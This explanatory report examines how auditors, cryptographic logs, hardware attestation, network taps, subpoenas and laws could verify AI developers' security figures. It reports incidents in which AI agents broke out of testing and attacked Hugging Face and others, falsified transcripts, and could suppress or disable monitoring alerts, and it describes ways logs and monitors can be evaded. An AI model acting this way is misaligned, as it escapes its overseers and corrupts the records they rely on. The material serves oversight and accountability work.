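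Witnesses also have to check that each new root extends the last one, or the developer could replace the log for everybody at once. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible, and warn that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows which entries nobody will check.

Certificate Transparency benefits from website owners, who have a reason to search its logs for certificates they never requested. Anyone who submits a certificate gets a signed receipt, and if the log can't later produce the entry, the receipt is evidence that the log is at fault. An AI developer's sweep contractor could submit each report to a similar log and keep the receipt. The developer then couldn't secretly omit a sweep that found a transmitter.

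### What a timestamp proves

To get a *trusted timestamp*, a developer sends a document's hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. The service never sees the document. Anyone who later receives the document can hash it and check the signature. *NovaFabric* (2026) combines such timestamps with a hash tree to seal records of AI agents' work, which it presents as a new use of established techniques.

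A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time, which would help in checking revision dates. For example, a February 2026 timestamp on Anthropic's policy on reporting violations could have shown that the text existed before its publication in March. It would not have shown that staff had received the policy or that anyone was following it.

A timestamp cannot show that a rule had only one version. A developer could timestamp a strict rule and a lenient one on the same day and, after a breach, present whichever looks better. Recording every approved version in a tamper-evident log would make this harder, because an auditor could ask to see all of them.

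A timestamp also proves only that the text existed by a given date. A developer that claims to have written new rules in response to a breach could have taken them from a two-year-old draft. To rule that out, the document would have to contain something nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number published that morning.

### Proving a count without revealing the log

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For example, a developer could prove that the log with a certain root contains 9,000 requests labelled as blocked attacks without showing anyone the log.

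The developer and the auditor agree on a short program. The program reads the secret log, rebuilds the hash tree, checks that its root matches the one witnesses already hold, and counts the entries with the right label and date. Proof software translates every step into equations that a wrong count would not satisfy. It then produces a short proof that anyone can check using the program, the root and the count. Forging a proof would require breaking the underlying cryptography.

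Gu, Fang and Nawab (2024) built *PoneglyphDB*, a system that can prove the answer to a general database query is correct without revealing the underlying data. A company could use it, for example, to prove its average salary without revealing anyone's pay. The design still includes an auditor, trusted by both sides, who reads the raw database, verifies that it is authentic and confirms that it matches the published commitment. Without this step, a developer could invent a log and produce valid proofs about it.

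Gu and colleagues also warn that someone who asks enough questions may reconstruct private records from the answers. An outsider who could ask how many sweeps took place in each room on each day would soon have the full schedule. The developer therefore has to limit the questions, which gives it some control over what outsiders can check.

The experiment closest to verifying a count of security events comes from computer networking. *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) simulated four routers that published a hash of their traffic records every five seconds. The system then had to prove that totals calculated from the records were correct. For 3,000 records, the system took about 87 minutes to prove that it had combined them correctly and another 16 to prove the answer to one query. Checking a proof took three milliseconds.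 When the researchers altered records after the routers had published the hashes, the system could not generate a proof.

An and colleagues say that their prototype is too slow for immediate use in real networks. If the time grew in proportion to the number of records, combining 141,006 records would take almost three days and combining 481 million would take more than 26 years. Specialized software could be far faster, since the 3,000-record job needs about 35,000 hashes and An and colleagues cite a proof system that handles 600,000 a second on a laptop. A log of 24 sweeps should already be manageable, although an auditor with access could read the 24 reports directly.

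The proof is reliable only if the program and the software that translates it are correct. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) says that writing statements as equations is complex and error-prone. A mistake could let a false count pass, so somebody has to test the proof software too.

A more ambitious proof could also cover the labelling, by showing that an agreed detector classified each request as an attack. This is much harder if the detector is a language model. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company called Attestable announced in August 2026 that it had made such proofs practical for language models. Its system could handle only 16,000 tokens at a time, while many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions. The company described its benchmarks as alpha results.

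### Showing which software was running

Some processors can run software in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area meant to keep out even the machine's owner. When the software loads, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key, producing a *remote attestation*. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

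For an attack tally, the developer and the auditor could agree on one version of the detector with a fixed threshold. If each day's root came with an attestation, the developer could not secretly lower the threshold to inflate the count. An attestation could also support a revision date by showing when a storage system loaded the software that requires a colleague's approval to copy model weights.

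Attestation can do little to verify a sweep count, because most of the work in a sweep happens away from computers. A spectrum analyser could sign its readings, but the signature wouldn't show whether the technician had taken the analyser into the boardroom.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this kind of hardware to test an AI model without the developer revealing the model or the auditor revealing the questions. Both upload encrypted files to the sealed environment, which runs the test and publishes the score with an attestation that ties it to that exact model and test. The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and tried it on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download.

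The prototype cost $5.80 to process 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics processor. The paper puts the ratio at 21.7, but that matches the $2.61 cost on ordinary processors without the sealed environment. The prototype also processed fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202. Schnabl and colleagues think a production version on suitable graphics processors could cut the overhead to about five times. Attested logging should be much cheaper, because recording events takes far less computing than running a model.

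An attestation covers only the machine that produced it. A developer could run ten servers with approved logging software and send traffic it wants to hide through an eleventh. Researchers have also found ways to attack sealed environments, some of which are easier with physical access to the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes linking an attestation to a known cloud provider's certificates, which would help show that the machine is in that provider's data center. One version, designed to hide the machine's location within the provider's network, would require providers to publish lists they may be reluctant to release.

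The table shows the most that each method could establish about the three kinds of figure.

| Method | Sweep count | Revision date | Attack tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log with witnesses | Nobody removed a sweep after logging it | Nobody replaced a logged version of the rule | Nobody deleted or relabelled a logged request |
| Trusted timestamp | The sweep report existed by that time | The text existed by that time | The list of attacks existed by that time |
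| Zero-knowledge proof | The total matches the sweeps in the log | No other version appears in the log for that period | The total matches the requests labelled as blocked |
| Remote attestation | Very little | The machine had loaded the new safeguard | The approved detector was running |

### Events that never reach the log

All of these methods protect what someone recorded, but they cannot show that the log includes every event or that the labels are right. If a guard finds a transmitter and tells only a manager, the hash tree will have no entry for it. If an analyst mistakes a break-in for routine testing, the tree will preserve the mistake. A hash tree would also have preserved the false transcripts from OpenAI's agents if the agents had altered them before the system computed the hashes.

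The researchers who design these systems generally acknowledge their limits. An and colleagues assume that routers record traffic faithfully. Cheng, Apostolaki and colleagues, in *TrustSketch*, warn that attackers can exploit flaws in the measuring software to avoid detection. Crosby and Wallach note that someone could enter garbage in a log, and that insiders may want to act without leaving a record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which develops receipts for decisions by AI systems, states that logging can support oversight but doesn't satisfy oversight duties by itself.

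Certificate Transparency's designers intend browsers to reject any certificate that isn't in a log, so an unlogged certificate would be nearly useless. A developer could do the same for model weights by making its storage system refuse to release a file until the log has issued a receipt. This would not work against intruders who bypass the storage system's normal controls.

Sequence numbers can expose some omissions. If a system numbers every request on arrival, before anyone knows whether it is an attack, a log that jumps from 4,017 to 4,019 is missing a request. A sweep contractor's numbered work orders serve the same purpose. The person compiling the figure must not be able to reset the counter, and events that never received a number leave no gap to find.

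An auditor can also run surprise tests by sending hostile requests from ordinary-looking accounts, then demanding proof that each one is in the log. If the developer were dropping 1 percent of entries at random, 300 tests would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing it. A developer that drops only the most embarrassing entries would be harder to catch, so some tests should resemble those entries. For sweeps, the auditor could hide a dummy transmitter and check whether the log records its discovery.

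### Recording at a point the developer doesn't control

The most thorough way to narrow the gap is to record events before the developer can filter them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes such a system for governments that don't trust each other. Devices called *network taps* on the cables that connect AI servers to the outside would hash all passing traffic and send only the hashes to an outside verifier. The developer would keep the traffic itself.

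Later, the verifier would choose some of the hashes at random, and the developer would have to feed the matching traffic into isolated computers inside its own facility. Each side would supply some of these computers, which would check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the AI work that supposedly produced it. The computers would release a result only if their findings matched. The developer could not fabricate a convincing account of just the chosen samples, because it would have committed to all the traffic before the verifier chose.

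Taps could give an auditor of an attack tally a much better *population*, since every request would have to cross a monitored cable, but they could not be used to determine which requests were attacks. They also would not help verify an office sweep, where the nearest equivalent is the landlord's visitor log.

Nobody has demonstrated the whole system. Cankaya's target is for it to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback that could replace the isolated computers if the technology matures.

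Other work on verifying AI developers is also at an early stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies open research problems and more than 20 possible verification mechanisms, including hardware-backed certificates for AI workloads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the research nascent. Brundage and colleagues likewise think the highest assurance levels are not yet feasible.

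Developers can start publishing the roots of their security logs before that research is finished. They could begin with the records auditors are most likely to need, such as sweep reports, approved versions of rules and logs of access to model weights.

### Trust in chips and installers

Remote attestation replaces some trust in the developer with trust in the hardware's maker, which is Amazon in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype. They suggest running the same audit on hardware from several companies, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But every additional system receives the secret model and test questions, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

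Cankaya argues that rival governments should not rely on any chip that both sides have to trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya quotes a nuclear arms control review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

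Most readers of a company's security figures can accept more risk than that. To fake an attack tally through the hardware, a developer would have to exploit a flaw in the chip or get help from the manufacturer, and the manufacturer would be risking its whole business by helping. Trusting the manufacturer is less reasonable when readers want to know whether a government has secretly penetrated the developer.

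Trusting the people who install the taps is harder to avoid. A working tap on the wrong cable will accurately hash the wrong traffic, and a second cable can carry traffic around a tap. Cankaya's design therefore requires continuously monitoring the taps' wiring and everyone who enters the data center, including which devices they touch. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen components.

The two sides would also need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatched hash, since the cause could be a faulty memory chip rather than a cover-up. If a developer could blame every mismatch on faulty equipment, the hashes would do little to deter cheating.

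## What can laws, courts and outside witnesses add?

Cryptography and special hardware can protect only what a developer's systems record, but someone outside the company may have a separate record of the same event. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16, 2026, four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. If OpenAI had published an incident count during those four days, it would have left out the most serious incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI notes that, by the company's own account, it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

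### What victims and other companies can confirm

A victim's server logs can show when an intruder entered, which credentials it used, what it opened and when it left. They are a good check on a developer's account of an attack because the developer can't edit them, but they cover only what happened on the victim's servers. Hugging Face's servers could record connections and commands, but probably not whether one program or 700 separate agents had sent them. The figure of 700 came from OpenAI's transcripts.

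A victim may also have the evidence and not know it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't know until someone told it in September. A request from an AI agent can look much like one from a person, so the portal's staff would have needed a date or an internet address to find the agent's requests in the logs. If the portal deleted its logs after 90 days, some or all of the relevant entries could have been gone by September. Anthropic's models also had victims, and those the company reached in July hadn't noticed anything either.

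CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised in it to lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If OpenAI follows the framework, the number of incidents it discloses should rise even if its agents behave no worse.

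Hosting companies can confirm part of an attack tally. Suppose a developer reports blocking 30,000 hostile requests from 400 internet addresses in one day, and one hosting company had rented out 250 of those addresses. That company could check whether those 250 addresses sent traffic to the developer that day, and it might know who paid for them. It normally couldn't read the encrypted requests, so it couldn't tell whether they were hostile or whether the developer blocked them.

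Companies also exchange *indicators*, traces of an attack such as an internet address or the hash of a malicious file. If one developer reports a campaign from 400 addresses, and a second developer's logs contain similar requests from the same addresses that week, the first developer probably didn't invent the campaign. The match is most convincing if the second developer had flagged the addresses before the first shared them. Otherwise, it may have reclassified ordinary traffic because of the report.

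Attacks that fail quietly leave no witness of this kind. When a developer refuses a hostile request, nobody loses data, so nobody has a reason to complain. The attacker knows about the attempt but will rarely report it. Outsiders can therefore do much more to check a count of break-ins by a developer's models than a count of attacks that the developer says it stopped.

### Employees as witnesses

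Employees may know about events that left no trace outside the company. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public or the police. It reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff heard of it.

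Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had already objected internally. After what he called a "major security incident", he wrote a memo describing the company's security as "egregiously insufficient" against the theft of its key secrets by foreign actors, and shared it with some board members, according to the Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking a different document, which he said he had checked for sensitive information. The company said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

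California's SB 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a *catastrophic risk*. This roughly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

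An employee who knows that the company inflated its count of office sweeps might not meet either condition, and SB 53 might not cover a security guard at all. The law also doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among those an employee can safely report to. Other employment laws may offer some protection, but an employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question can't be sure of it.

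### The dismissals at OpenAI

That uncertainty became a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers because they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told reporters that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

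The most detailed account is in The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with that person to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

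The researchers say the stated reason was a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, and he denied doing so. All three had recently raised concerns about new AI designs that could be harder to monitor.

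Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. OpenAI has not specified what the researchers shared, and the deleted messages might have supported either account. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks. It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule and OpenAI enforced it more harshly because they were critics.

Whoever is right, employees may now be more reluctant to talk to evaluators, and evaluators depend on employees to learn which records exist. Clearer rules about what they can share would help. In October, Anthropic announced an agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. An employee with such a list doesn't have to guess whether answering a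 question about a missing log could get them fired.

### California's count of 80

Governments can act without waiting for an employee to come forward. On November 16, 2026, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over the cyberattacks by its agents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing dangerous models without adequate controls. According to the complaint, OpenAI had also recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", which was a new figure.

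California said this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An admission to an investigator is somewhat better evidence than a press release, because a company faces legal consequences for misleading an investigator and has little reason to exaggerate its own failures. But the figure still comes from OpenAI, and the state doesn't claim to have counted the incidents itself.

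What OpenAI counted is also unclear. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are cases the company reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been unlike the Hugging Face attack, with an agent crossing an internal boundary but not reaching anyone else's systems. The public also can't tell whether the 80 include the 53 cases of users' images that OpenAI disclosed in September.

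The state accuses OpenAI of withholding the information needed to answer these questions. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office said the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

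OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited the company's technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort". He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

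No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The state makes them "based on information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but has not yet proved them. Some repeat OpenAI's own disclosures, so they are less likely to be disputed. For example, Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents ever did so, incident counts based on those alerts could be too low.

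If the case goes ahead, California could ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over the list behind the 80. Investigators could then check whether it included incidents that victims and researchers had found independently. If 18 of 20 such incidents were on the list, it would be about 90 percent complete for incidents that outsiders tend to notice, although a sample of 20 is consistent with anything from about 68 to 99 percent. The list would probably be less complete for incidents that are harder to notice.

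The unit of counting also affects the penalty. California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two named defendants would together owe at most $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court might instead count the people OpenAI misled, which could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and these orders would probably matter more to the company.

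### What investigators can demand

A state can demand records before it sues. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests of OpenAI about the July attack. The requests are for underlying documents rather than a total, and they include everything about other incidents in which OpenAI's models gained unauthorized access to a computer, account or database.

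Several of its instructions address problems that an invited auditor often can't solve:

- OpenAI must provide earlier versions of each document, which could expose a silent edit to a security rule.
- It must preserve relevant records, and for any that no longer exist, it must say who destroyed them, when and why.
- It must list each document that it withholds as legally privileged, with the date, the author and the basis for the claim.
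- Whoever compiles the response must sign an affidavit.

The subpoena also asks OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of its model testing. Investigators would then know whom to interview, but the company would have to compile a list of its internal critics.

A subpoena doesn't guarantee a full answer, as California's complaint shows. The recipient can dispute its scope or claim privilege, and the state may have to ask a judge to enforce it. The records can also stay secret for a long time, because investigators don't normally publish what they receive.

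Other official statements carry less force. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that the company "released" an experimental model in July, while the Iowa Attorney General says it "unleashed" one. But OpenAI was testing the model internally and had not released it to the public. The difference affects any count of incidents caused by publicly available models, so a government's description of an incident needs checking too.

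The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency asked for some marketing materials and reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives and send demands to third parties. These further details come from an unnamed source.

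The FTC could use marketing materials and internal records to compare what a company told customers about its security with what its own staff knew. Demands to third parties could produce records that neither developer controls. But the inquiry has not produced any public findings, and the subpoenas don't show that either company broke the law.

### Which laws reach a security figure

Investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong. Newer AI laws require developers to disclose some information routinely, but none appears to require publishing a count of sweeps or blocked attacks.

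| Measure | What it calls for | Could it test a published count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published policy, model reports and incident reports | Mainly through its ban on misleading statements |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published policy and incident reports | Only for incidents that developers must report |
| Illinois' SB 315 | An annual audit from 2028 | Only if the audit's scope includes the count |
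| California's auditor registry | A list of auditors | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act | Documentation and incident reports, with evaluations by the Commission | If the Commission asks for the records |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor, both voluntary | If the company and its auditor agree to it |

SB 53 comes closer to covering revision dates than any other security figure. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. If the developer complies, outsiders can date a change to the official framework to within about a month. The requirement doesn't apply to internal rules.

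SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines the term narrowly. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore lose control of its agents 80 times and have to file few reports or none. This may help explain why the title page of California's complaint cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53.

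The most useful provision for checking voluntary figures may be the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A developer that invented a low count of attempts to steal its model weights might violate this ban. A false count of office sweeps would be a harder case, because the state would have to show that it bears on catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would cover many honest mistakes. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

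New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A company that is slow to make that determination can therefore report long after the incident and still meet the deadline. As in California, the reports will go to the state.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattacks, and to track, document and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. The European Commission can also demand documents and evaluate models itself. It could use these powers to examine the records behind a developer's count, subject to confidentiality rules.

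Illinois' SB 315 adds regular outside audits, which the California and New York laws lack. But an auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework would have no reason to verify the number of attacks reported in a blog post. California's registry could make auditors easier to identify, but it wouldn't require developers to hire one.

The White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NPR notes that it isn't binding. A company that ignored it might be embarrassed, but a company's signature isn't evidence that an audit has taken place.

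### When defence contractors scored themselves

Since the end of 2017, US defense contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 security requirements published by NIST. At first, the Pentagon largely relied on the contractors' own assessments of whether they met them.

The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General audited a group of contractors in 2019 and found that they had not consistently put the required protections in place. Some lacked strong passwords or multifactor authentication, and some had not fixed known vulnerabilities. Some also failed to document and track security incidents properly, so their incident counts would have been unreliable even if reported honestly. The audit also faulted Pentagon offices for not checking contractors' systems before awarding contracts.

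From November 2020, the Pentagon required many contractors to submit a security score, which most calculated themselves. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most unmet requirements, so the lowest possible score is −203.

One of them was MORSECORP, which reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its true score was −142, meaning it had lost 252 of the 313 available points rather than six. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. In 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

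The government brought that case under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. A private person with inside knowledge can start a case on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the proceeds. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation but offers no comparable reward.

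In another case, the Justice Department alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a computing environment that didn't exist, so the score described none of the systems that handled military information. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have missed this, because the problem was in which systems the score covered. Georgia Tech settled for $875,000 in 2025, without a finding of liability.

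In November 2025, the Pentagon began phasing in a certification program that requires many contractors to have an outside assessor check the 110 requirements every three years. A senior official at the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies. Contractors with less sensitive information can still assess themselves. The program reduces reliance on the contractor's word, but a conflict of interest remains because the contractor hires and pays the assessor.

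The False Claims Act could apply to an AI developer that gave the government a false security figure to win or keep a contract. It would be much harder to use against a false count in a blog post, because the government would have to show that the falsehood mattered to its decision to pay. Defence contractors also had a shared list of requirements that an assessor could check them against. AI developers have no shared definition of a sweep or an attack, so a developer accused of inflating its count could reply that it used a different one.

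### The SolarWinds case

Securities law may apply to statements unrelated to government contracts. SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, disclosed in December 2020 that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about weak security before and after the attack.

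In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He threw out claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts because their statements about the company's commitment to security were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. But he allowed fraud claims to continue over a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which gave specific details about passwords and limits on who could access its systems. The SEC alleged that internal messages and presentations contradicted those details.

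The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. Still, the 2024 ruling suggests that a specific claim about security carries more legal risk than a vague one. If so, a developer that reports blocking 9,000 attacks is more exposed to a lawsuit than one that calls attacks "frequent". This should make the specific figure a little more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to stay vague.

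### Four models for AI companies

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, examines seven American programs that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concludes that such programs need capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. Programs weak in one of these tended to have more gaps in security. The Pentagon's early approach to contractors fits this pattern, since it set detailed requirements but did little to check that contractors met them.

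Mitch and colleagues then outlined three compliance programs for AI developers and a fourth approach based on self-regulation.

| Approach | Main ways to check developers | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Audits, inspections, government penetration tests, incident and quarterly risk reports, whistleblowers | High | High |
| Authorization to sell to federal agencies | Third-party audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Medium | Medium |
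| Certification run by industry | Third-party audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No common system | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements about programs that don't yet exist, and Mitch and colleagues don't name a best choice. They suggest that strict government standards may be warranted if decision-makers think advanced AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and lighter approaches if decision-makers take a more measured view of the risk. Stricter rules would cost developers more and could slow innovation or keep out smaller companies. Developers might also cooperate more genuinely with industry certification than with rules imposed from outside, because they would have helped write it.

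The White House Accord resembles the fourth approach, although it also calls for outside auditors, as the third does. A bill under discussion in Congress would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, which would be closer to the first approach, according to CNA.

Of the checks in the table, government penetration tests could help the most in verifying a developer's tally of attacks. In these tests, authorized hackers try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Their attempts, including any the developer blocked, would leave an outside record to compare with the developer's next count, as an auditor's planted attacks would.
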